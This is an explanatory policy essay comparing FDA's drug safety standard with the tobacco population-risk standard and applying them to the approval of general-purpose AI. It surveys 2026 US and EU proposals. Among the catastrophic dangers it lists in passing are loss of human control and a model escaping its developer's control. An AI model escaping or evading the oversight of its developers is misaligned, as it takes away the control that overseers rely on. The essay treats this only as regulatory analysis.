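# Approving general-purpose AI: proof of safety or evidence of lower risk to the population

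## What the two standards ask and where they come from

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for. A familiar example is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which can draft a letter, debug software and answer a question about chest pain. Since 2023, policy researchers have proposed that developers of the most capable systems should need a public reviewer's approval before release, as drug companies do before they sell a drug. The reviewer would need a standard for deciding which systems to approve. United States law contains two very different standards, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies both. For drugs, it applies a demonstrated-safety standard, under which the maker must show that the product is acceptably safe and that it works. For new tobacco products, it applies a population-risk standard, under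 which a product may be sold if the population as a whole, including non-users, would suffer less harm with it than without it.

The two standards can lead to opposite decisions about the same release. In an invented example, ten million people use an older AI assistant, and its mistakes about medicines, wiring and the like cause 1,000 serious injuries a year, or 100 per million users. A developer wants to release a new assistant that injures people at half that rate. All ten million users would switch to it, and two million people who had never used an assistant, and had come to no harm of this kind, would start. With 12 million users and 50 injuries per million, the new assistant would be expected to cause 600 injuries a year. A reviewer applying a population-risk standard compares 600 with 1,000 and allows the release. Another reviewer, applying a safety rule that permits at most 200 serious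 injuries a year, refuses it. The older assistant would fail that rule too, but it is not under review and stays in use. The refusal therefore leaves 400 avoidable injuries a year in place, which the safety rule does not take into account.

Both reviewers did the arithmetic correctly. But American drug law is much less rigid than the colleague's limit of 200, and "safe" means something there that many people who make the comparison would not expect.

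### The drug standard

Congress built the drug standard in stages. In 1937 a toxic solvent in a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the following year Congress required makers of new drugs to supply evidence of safety before sale. It added proof of effectiveness in *Public Law 87-781* (1962). Under section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a company must now file an application with full reports of its investigations into whether its drug is safe and effective. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through FDA, then has 180 days, or longer by agreement, to approve the application or offer the company a hearing.

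The grounds for refusal put the burden of proof on the company. The Secretary must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, and also if the results "do not show that such drug is safe" under the conditions on its label. The Secretary must also refuse if the company has left out adequate tests by "all methods reasonably applicable", or if there is too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. The company must therefore produce the evidence, and its application fails if that evidence falls short. If Congress had put the burden on FDA, FDA would have had to approve the drug in that case.

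The company must also show that the drug is effective, with "substantial evidence" that it will do what its label claims. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. Controls are needed because patients can change, or seem to change, for many reasons besides the drug. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. A typical controlled trial gives the drug to one group and a placebo or an existing treatment to a comparable group. Whatever would have happened anyway happens in both groups, so the difference between them estimates what the drug did. Congress applied this definition only to effectiveness, and evidence about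 safety can come from a wider range of sources, including laboratory work and reports of adverse events.

AI policy borrows FDA's standard of substantial evidence as a model of rigour, but the number of trials that standard requires is disputed and has changed over time. FDA long wanted two. If a worthless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking good in one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking good in two independent ones. In 1997 Congress let FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued the studies behind every novel drug that FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number per approval was one. Early in 2026 two FDA leaders announced in a medical journal that one trial would be the default. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted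 in BioSpace's *It's Official* (2026), objected that he had worked on products with a great first study and a disappointing second. FDA's position has since become less clear, because its revised draft guidance does not explicitly endorse a one-trial default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026).

A drug can count as safe even if it can cause harm. FDA reasons in *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) that because all drugs can have adverse effects, showing that a drug is safe requires showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. The U.S. Supreme Court took the same view in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Terminally ill cancer patients had sued for access to Laetrile, a substance related to a compound in fruit kernels, and an appeals court had ruled that "safety"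 and "effectiveness" had no reasonable application to people who would die regardless of treatment. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that few if any drugs are free of risk for everyone, and that a drug is unsafe, for the dying as for anyone else, if its possible benefit does not offset its potential to injure or kill. He added that even a harmless substance becomes dangerous when a patient takes it instead of a treatment that works.

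That last remark concerns people using a new product in place of an older product, a professional or nothing, which later sections call substitution. Substitution plays a modest part in the drug standard, where FDA considers what other treatments exist and how risky they are. FDA tolerates more risk when patients have no alternative, and less when safer treatments are plentiful or the drug is meant to prevent illness in healthy people, so no single number could serve as the limit in all these cases.

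FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for the patients and conditions of use stated on the label. A company whose drug would do more harm than good among patients in general can sometimes still win approval by narrowing the label to a group that benefits from it. FDA can also reject a drug that some individuals would gladly take at their own risk, because it judges the drug for the intended patients as a whole.

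FDA considers people outside that group only in exceptional cases. For vaccines and other products for communicable diseases, it considers disease transmission. For opioid painkillers and other controlled substances, it considers misuse and accidental exposure among people other than the patients. These exceptions matter for AI because they show that a demonstrated-safety standard can cover harm to third parties when the product makes such harm likely. Even with them, it is not a standard for the whole population, because the company must still show that the drug works for its labelled use.

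### The tobacco standard

Some nicotine products could fall under either regime. An e-cigarette counts as a tobacco product unless its maker markets it with therapeutic claims, in which case it counts as a drug (Lindblom, 2020, *What Is "Appropriate for the Protection of the Public Health"*). Which standard applies therefore depends on the purpose the maker declares, which lawyers call the intended use.

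In 1996, FDA claimed jurisdiction over cigarettes and smokeless tobacco under the existing food and drug law and issued a rule against underage use. The industry sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given FDA this authority. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the Court reasoned in part that if FDA had jurisdiction over products this harmful, it would have to ban them, which would plainly contradict what Congress intended.

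Congress responded in 2009 with a separate statute, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. In its report on the bill, *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce explained that it had not reused the drug test because a new standard was "more appropriate for inherently dangerous tobacco products" than "safe" or "safe and effective". The bill also barred FDA from banning a whole class of tobacco products, such as all cigarettes. About 43 million American adults smoked at the time, and smoking killed more than 400,000 people a year. Under those conditions, a demand for proof of safety would have left cigarettes on sale, though none could have met it, and shut out new products that might have drawn smokers away from cigarettes.

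The replacement test is whether marketing the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Section 910 of the U.S. Congress's *111th Congress Public Law 31* directs the Secretary to judge this by the risks and benefits to the population as a whole, including users and non-users. The Secretary must consider whether the product makes existing tobacco users more or less likely to stop, and whether it makes non-users more or less likely to start.

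An example with invented figures shows why both matter. Suppose a new nicotine product does one-tenth of the harm of cigarettes. A smoker who completely switches avoids nine-tenths of the harm of smoking, and a person who would otherwise have used nothing takes on one-tenth, so nine such newcomers cancel the gain from one switcher. If the product does half the harm of cigarettes, a single newcomer cancels it. In general, if a product does a fraction *r* of the harm of cigarettes, the break-even number of newcomers per switcher is (1 − *r*)/*r*. The same product can therefore pass in a country where most buyers are smokers and fail in one where most are teenagers.

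This standard can admit a product that everyone agrees is dangerous, but its burden of proof is as strict as drug law's. The Secretary must deny an application if there is "a lack of a showing" that the product meets the test, so an applicant with too little evidence is refused. Congress allowed more flexibility in the type of evidence. The determination rests on well-controlled investigations "when appropriate", but the Secretary may accept other valid scientific evidence if it is sufficient to evaluate the product. That flexibility is hard to avoid, because a clinical trial of smokers cannot show how many sixteen-year-olds will take up a product once it is on sale.

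Lindblom, who directed the policy office of FDA's tobacco centre from 2011 to 2014, found that the statute does not say how large or how likely the net gain must be, or whether FDA may accept some chance of a net loss. He reported that, as of 2020, no court had significantly clarified the standard. An FDA official said in 2019 that the agency looked for the potential to decrease illness or death, but did not say whether that potential had to exceed the potential to increase them. Lindblom did firmly conclude that the test concerns health alone, and that costs and other non-health effects matter only to the extent that they change the net effect on health. If lawmakers applied the same rule to AI, the time an assistant saves its users would not in itself count as a benefit.

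A maker can also skip the full review by showing that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one on the US market as of 15 February 2007, without having to show any improvement. The R Street Institute's *What does the FDA approve?* objects that this gives conventional cigarettes a lighter review than e-cigarettes, whose makers have to make the full case. R Street favours products that reduce the harm of smoking, but its objection follows from the text of the Act.

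### Three tests

Some notation helps distinguish the possible rules. Let *R*₁ be the harm a reviewer expects in the population over a year if the release goes ahead, and *R*₀ the harm she expects in the baseline, where it does not. Let *L* be a fixed limit and *ε* a small positive allowance, both of which somebody has to choose.

- The fixed-limit test: *R*₁ < *L*. Harm with the system stays below a set ceiling, whatever the world would have been like otherwise.
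- The small-allowance test: *R*₁ − *R*₀ < *ε*. The system adds no more than a little harm to the baseline.
- The net-reduction test: *R*₁ − *R*₀ < 0. There is less harm with the system than without it.

A fixed limit applies to absolute risk, the total risk from a system. The other two tests apply to marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a baseline. The table uses invented numbers, with a limit of 200 serious injuries a year and an allowance of 20. The first row shows the assistant from the opening example. Every user of the older system switches to it, so all the remaining harm comes from the new system.

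| Release | *R*₀ | *R*₁ | Change | Fixed limit | Small allowance | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer assistant that replaces a worse one | 1,000 | 600 | −400 | fails | passes | passes |
| New tool where few people used AI before | 50 | 150 | +100 | passes | fails | fails |
| Minor upgrade, slightly worse | 1,000 | 1,010 | +10 | fails | passes | fails |

Minor upgrades need particular attention because people often mistake the small-allowance test for the net-reduction test. Both subtract the baseline, and both are called marginal risk. But a developer who shows that a model adds little to existing dangers has shown only that the change is small, and it may still be a change for the worse. Any release that passes the net-reduction test also passes the small-allowance test, but not the reverse. Small additions also accumulate. If the reviewer resets the baseline after each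 release, twenty upgrades that each add ten injuries will all pass, even though they add 200 injuries in total.

Tobacco law's full review comes closest to the net-reduction test, while its alternative route for equivalent products works more like a small allowance. Drug law matches none of the three tests exactly, because none of them includes a term for benefit. It roughly requires that expected benefit to the patients a drug is labelled for exceed expected harm to them, with harm to others added where FDA has reason to look for it. The fixed-limit test is a simplified form of demonstrated safety, closer to what many people imagine drug law to be.

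All of these quantities are forecasts, and the inequalities do not specify how sure a reviewer must be. A release might have a 60 percent chance of preventing 400 injuries and a 40 percent chance of causing 300. It would prevent 120 injuries on average, so it would pass the net-reduction test if the reviewer went by the average. It would fail if the reviewer had to be 95 percent confident that harm would fall, because the chance of that is only 60 percent. Lindblom found that the tobacco statute leaves the required level of confidence open, and anyone who writes a population-risk standard for AI will have to set one or leave it to the reviewer.

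### How the drug comparison reached AI policy

The comparison was already common when the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, developed it at length in *Safe before sale* (2023). The institute interviewed 20 experts and reviewed the literature on FDA oversight to see what would carry over to foundation models, its term for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 on which other companies build products. Its main template was FDA's treatment of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category, which includes mechanical heart valves. *Safe before sale* judges foundation models to be at least as complex as these devices and more novel, with risks that could be as severe. It recommends, among other things, requiring approval before a model reaches the market, third-party audits, and shifting the burden of proof to developers.

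The institute acknowledged that the FDA template fits general-purpose AI badly in some respects. Medical devices are not general-purpose, so FDA mostly assesses their safety and efficacy in narrow contexts. The institute doubted that such a review could fully deal with systemic risks or unexpected capabilities. It also said that high compliance costs might favour large companies that already dominate the field.

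In 2024 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, examined the idea of an "FDA for AI" function by function, with drugs as its main example. It most valued the burden of proof in premarket review, which makes the manufacturer prove safety, whereas the prevailing American approach to AI relied on journalists, auditors or whistleblowers to find harm after the fact. It also valued the requirement to show efficacy. AI companies prefer red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but AI Now pointed out that this tests only for weaknesses and gives no evidence that the product works.

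The whole judgment of a drug rests on its stated use, and AI Now found the comparison between drugs and AI weakest on this point. A general-purpose system is hard to evaluate for safety and efficacy because nobody knows its full range of uses. The institute noted that FDA's enforcement is most intense at the level of a particular end product. For the underlying models, it suggested looking to other approaches, such as how financial regulators handle systemic risk. It also observed that the "user" of an AI system is often not the person it is used on. For example, when an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the applicants it rejects had no say in the purchase, and a review of only the benefits and risks for the employer would leave them out.

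## What current laws and proposals require developers to show

Neither the United States nor the European Union has adopted the drug standard or the tobacco standard for general-purpose AI. As of December 2026, the European Union has binding rules that developers mostly apply to themselves. The United States has a voluntary federal review, a few state laws and about a dozen proposals that Congress has not passed. The labels on these schemes can be misleading, since a "testing" scheme can let a developer release a model that did badly in the tests, and a "transparency" scheme can include a power to block a model.

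When reading any of these laws or proposals, it helps to ask what the developer must show, what the reviewer compares the model with, who carries the burden of proof, and who can stop the release.

### How to read a rule

Drug law requires a company to show that the drug itself is safe for its labelled use. Other rules require a developer to show that it took reasonable care, and still others require only documents, such as a safety plan and a report of test results. These rules are easy to confuse because the same tests may supply the evidence for all of them. But a developer can take reasonable care and still build a dangerous model, and it can meet a documentation rule with an honest report of alarming results.

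A reviewer can compare a model's risk with a fixed limit, with the model's benefits, or with the baseline (the situation without the release). Many AI rules indicate the comparison only with an adjective, such as "significant" or "acceptable", that somebody then has to interpret.

The burden of proof includes the duty to produce evidence and the risk of losing if that evidence falls short, and a law can assign them to different parties. Drug law puts both on the company. Another law might require a developer to run tests and hand over the results, yet let it release the model unless the government proves the model dangerous. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could release the model under this second kind of law but not under one that works like drug law.

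Suppose reviewers test 100 new models and find good evidence that 30 are acceptably safe and 10 are dangerous, with inconclusive results for the other 60. If developers must prove safety, 30 models go on sale, compared with 90 if the government must prove danger, even though the tests and the definition of acceptable risk are the same. Better tests would leave fewer inconclusive results, so the burden of proof would matter less.

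An agency, a judge or the developer itself can have the power to stop a release. Delay before release costs the developer money, so it has reason to supply evidence quickly. Once the model is released, the developer benefits from delay because the model stays in use while the government builds its case.

### The White House and the states

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, compared the vetting of AI models to the approval of drugs. Taken literally, that would put the burden of proof on developers and give an agency a veto. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June did neither. Two House members, writing that week in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described it as asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review. The order also rules out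 mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In July the White House said there would be no "FDA for AI".

On paper, then, an American developer need not show the federal government anything before releasing a model, but practice may be stricter. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal oversight. On its page for the blueprint, ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, developers cannot know what to show officials, or whether evidence that was enough last month will be enough next month.

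The binding American rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, but no official has to approve a model before release. New York and Illinois have related laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, compares several such frameworks. It finds that they share core duties, including publishing a safety protocol, identifying dangerous capabilities and reducing the risk of catastrophe, but differ on what to govern. These duties mostly require developers to produce evidence, and let them decide whether that evidence is good enough.

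### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a summary of the results and, at least every six months, a report on how much risk remains after their safeguards. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would publish a review and state any disagreement about the level of risk.

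All of that is a duty to produce evidence. Anthropic says that there should also be a way to block or deter dangerous models, but it offers lawmakers a menu and does not choose from it. Under one option, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the outcome.
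- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the developer from deploying more covered models until it corrects the violation, and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Under this option, a developer that skipped the evaluation would be in violation, much as a drug company would. But if a qualified evaluator with full access reported that she could not tell whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the developer would have committed none of the four violations, and the model would stay on the market. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against overreach would make this explicit by stating that the agency "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". An FDA reviewer who finds a company's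 data unconvincing can refuse the drug, whereas this agency would need someone else's finding of danger. The restriction is meant to prevent an agency with wide discretion from favouring one company or punishing another for unrelated reasons. Anthropic suggests holding all models of equal capability to the same standard for the same reason.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress, which the law firm Baker Botts summarised in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable risk that it would soon kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt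 the model. Commerce officials could not halt the model themselves even if they concluded that the danger was imminent, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico.

The draft bill is narrower than the June list of options. Under the option above, a missing or poor evaluation could have held up further releases, but under the draft it would not by itself justify blocking a model. Automated AI research is no longer among the dangers that can justify a block. The damage and casualty figures mirror those in California's law, but California uses them to define the dangers a developer must plan for, while the draft bill uses them to define when a judge may intervene. A threshold that works well for deciding what a safety plan should cover may be far too high for deciding when to stop a model.

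Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies had recently disclosed caused damage over $1 billion or widespread deaths. A court could still have considered them, because the test is the risk of such harm and a minor incident can reveal a major risk. But their limited harm suggests that the government's task would be hard, since Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a disaster worse than any so far was close. Much of its evidence would come from outside evaluators, whom developers could pay directly as long as the pay did not depend on the results. In its June framework, Anthropic had warned that companies might seek out lenient evaluators, and suggested pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators as remedies.

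Anthropic's chief executive went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and pacing the frontier. These would include a government power to block models it deems unsafe and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such thresholds would shift the burden of proof to the developer, because an inconclusive test would hold the developer back, whereas under the draft bill it would have let the model through. Amodei presented the plan as an early outline, and its effect would depend largely on who decides whether a company has met a threshold.

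OpenAI's blueprint, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", also relies on evidence from developers. Its main requirements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and conditions on government procurement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research group, objects that all of these depend on methods that do not yet exist, and that the blueprint does not state these prerequisites. The objection also applies to Anthropic's framework, in which the company concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation does not exist yet. Until one does, many evaluations will be inconclusive, and the side that carries the burden of proof will lose those cases.

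### Bills and drafts in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill closest to drug law in how it weighs risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House in July 2026. The July version puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI-related development spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verifier to assess whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as enough mitigation that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

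The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but a drug company has to prove the benefit in controlled investigations, for a use stated on the drug's label. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the label, and the benefits need only be "anticipated". The Act also doesn't require developers to wait for a favourable assessment before releasing a model. The verifier works continuously, and if it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

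The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. The Secretary could act first and defend the decision afterwards, which Anthropic's draft would not allow.

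The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes a comparison. The harm must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model helps someone develop or release a weapon, the help counts only if it was "not otherwise publicly available", so a reviewer has to discount what an attacker could have found without the model. The bill requires no such comparison for a model that evades its developer's control.

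Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have preempted state law by stopping states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her 19 November outline would let states keep more protective laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

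Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill built on a "duty of care". Companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and negotiators wanted the government to be able to block models it deemed unsafe, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

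The duty of care in the proposed Senate AI bill concerns a developer's conduct. A developer could show that it had taken every reasonable step, yet officials could still consider its model too dangerous and seek to block it. If the case went to court, the outcome might depend on whether the company had to prove its model safe or the government had to prove it unsafe. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and that nobody had published a text by mid-September.

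Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency. It would reserve government intervention for emergencies, with authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words. Maloy described a lower bar than proof that a model is safe, saying that companies ought to show "they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

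The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast notes that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

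Congress had passed none of these by the start of December, and bills lapse if it does not pass them by early January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues judged that it was still unclear what the next Congress would do on AI.

### Proposals that require approval first

The National AI Charter Act, which Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, released as a framework on 1 October, would require developers to demonstrate a high-risk AI system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and receive federal approval before release. The whole burden of proof would fall on developers, because an inconclusive test would leave them without approval. AI companies would also need a charter to exist, with reapproval every ten years. Congress would charter those worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones, according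 to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

Jayapal took bank licensing as her model. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, while under a charter scheme regulators also assess the organisation. That could suit general-purpose systems, whose uses nobody can list in advance. But a trustworthy company can still release a harmful product, so it is still necessary to decide how safe a system must be.

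A Brookings Institution brief proposes a narrower rule, under which makers of AI companions (chatbots that people use for friendship or romance) would have to prove safety first. This avoids some of the difficulty that the AI Now Institute found in the drug comparison, because a companion has a recognisable purpose that a reviewer can test it for.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would require developers to get approval from a new federal department before deploying advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Development of covered systems would stop until the department had staff and safety rules in place. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy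 or disempower humanity. No evidence could earn approval for such a system. By contrast, Congress does not allow FDA to ban cigarettes as a class.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding and defines risk more broadly than the American definitions do. Its systemic risks include large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities behind such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception and that the duties shouldn't apply, but the burden is on the developer to substantiate this.

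Developers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. They do not need approval before release, so the European Commission usually acts on a model that people are already using. Under enforcement powers that took effect in August 2026, the Commission can investigate a model, request that its developer restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines.

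The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show compliance, comes closer to proof of safety. A developer that signs must set and justify criteria for deciding whether systemic risks are acceptable. It must also define measurable tiers of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and allow a safety margin for errors in its own assessment. It commits to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. A separate rule reduces the work required for models similar to ones already judged safe.

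Under this commitment, inconclusive evidence should stop a release. But the developer writes the criteria and is the first to apply them. Suppose, using invented figures, that two developers have identical models and each estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe per year. One sets its limit at 1 in 10,000 and releases the model. The other sets its limit at 1 in a million and holds it back. Both have followed their own criteria, and the AI Office must decide whether the laxer limit is adequately justified. With drugs, FDA itself decides how much risk is acceptable and whether a drug meets that standard.

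### Which standard each text applies

The table answers the four questions for each text. The fourth column gives the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive, which shows who bears the burden of proof.

| Text | What the developer must show | Compared with | If evidence is inconclusive | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing; review is voluntary | No required comparison | Release goes ahead | Nobody, under the order |
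| US practice, as ARI describes it | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unclear | The administration |
| Anthropic's framework | Test results, remaining risk, independent review | "Significant" catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead if the evaluation was sound | An agency or a court, depending on the option |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, safety plan, public reports | Over $1 billion in damage or over 50 casualties | Release goes ahead | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
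| OpenAI's blueprint | Severe-risk evaluations, reports, audits | Measures still to be developed | Depends on those measures | Procurement gate, for government purchases |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety framework, audit, independent verification | The model's anticipated benefits | Release goes ahead | Secretary of Commerce, subject to the courts |
| Senate draft | Reasonable steps against catastrophe | Reasonable conduct | Unsettled | The government, subject to the courts |
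| SAFE AI Act outline | Safety framework and incident reports | "Serious and immediate danger" | Release probably goes ahead | The government, in an emergency |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Safety in a government facility | A safety standard still to be written | No approval | Federal authorities |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Compliance with a new department's rules | Rules still to be written | No approval | The new department |
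| EU AI Act | Evaluation and reduction of systemic risk | Systemic risk at EU level | Release goes ahead | The Commission, usually afterwards |
| EU Code of Practice | Reasons why the risk is acceptable | The developer's own criteria | Developer should hold back | The developer, then the Commission |

Jayapal's framework, the Sanders and Casar bill and the Brookings brief require developers to prove safety to an outside party, while the European Code requires developers to satisfy themselves first. Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act require the government to prove danger before it can keep a model off the market, and the SAFE AI outline appears to do the same. Anthropic's June framework falls between these two groups, because a developer can lose for failing to produce evidence but not for producing inconclusive evidence. Drug law also requires developers to prove in controlled studies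 that their product works, which even the strictest of these proposals do not.

No text in the table requires a developer to show that its release would reduce harm to the population. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because its verifiers weigh benefits against catastrophic risk, but they could still be satisfied with a model that is expected to increase deaths overall. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but its everyday mistakes about medicines would kill 600 people a year, one at a time. It also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 100,000 people, which averages 100 deaths a year. A verifier would compare the 500 lives saved with the 100 expected deaths from an attack and be satisfied. The 600 everyday deaths are not part of catastrophic risk, so she would count them only if she chose to subtract them from the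 benefits. A reviewer applying the population-risk standard would have to count them, and would refuse approval because 200 more people would be expected to die each year with the model than without it.

Under Jayapal's framework, testers could make the opposite mistake and refuse an assistant that would have replaced a more dangerous one. In a government facility, they would see how often the new assistant injures people but not what its users would stop using.

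Developers defend their own existence with arguments about risk to the whole population. Amodei writes that the idea behind Anthropic was that a company building AI responsibly could leave the world at less risk than if the company had never existed. This argument applies the net-reduction test to a whole company. He also acknowledges that a leading company adds risk by accelerating the field. His five principles for legislation do not include a duty to show a net reduction in risk.

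## Showing that a general-purpose system is safe and effective

A developer that has to prove safety must first agree with the reviewer on what the approval covers. A drug reviewer approves a particular molecule at a stated dose for the use on its label. A large language model has no equally obvious unit to approve. The same model may run a public chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software, each with its own instructions, filters and access to other programs, and the developer may replace the model within months. The reviewer could approve the model, each product that contains it, or only one version of either.

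### What the reviewer approves

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* which features of the drug industry make FDA's system workable, and whether frontier AI shares them. They define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. This works for drugs because regulators can identify the product and the firm behind it, know which harms to look for, and can see that the firm ran its tests. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions less well.

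It is hard to define the product being approved, because other companies can change a model's behaviour after release by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by adding software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. It is unclear which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Where a regulator draws that line also affects how much it can learn from experience. FDA can pool reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but two reports that name the same chatbot may concern systems that behave quite differently.

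Approving each product would suit everyday mistakes, since the harm from a wrong answer about a dose depends on who reads it and what the product does with it. But companies that build products on someone else's model often lack the expertise and inside information to test it thoroughly. Product approval also does little about theft. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the product's filters. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an unsuccessful drug, by contrast, mostly sits on a shelf. They ask whether developers should need approval for some activities, such as a large training run, before any release.

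A reviewer could examine the model for dangers that are present wherever its weights are used, such as help with weapons, and separately examine each product built on it for dangers that depend on the product's users. Each approval would have to name a version, because an update can change the behaviour that the tests measured.

Even with the product settled, the reviewer would know less than a drug reviewer about what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, so researchers have developed standard ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it occurs. With frontier AI, nobody can be sure that a list of possible harms is complete, and many of the listed harms have no reliable probability estimate. Red-teaming can also miss harms because testers mostly try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that American regulators ran before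 the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

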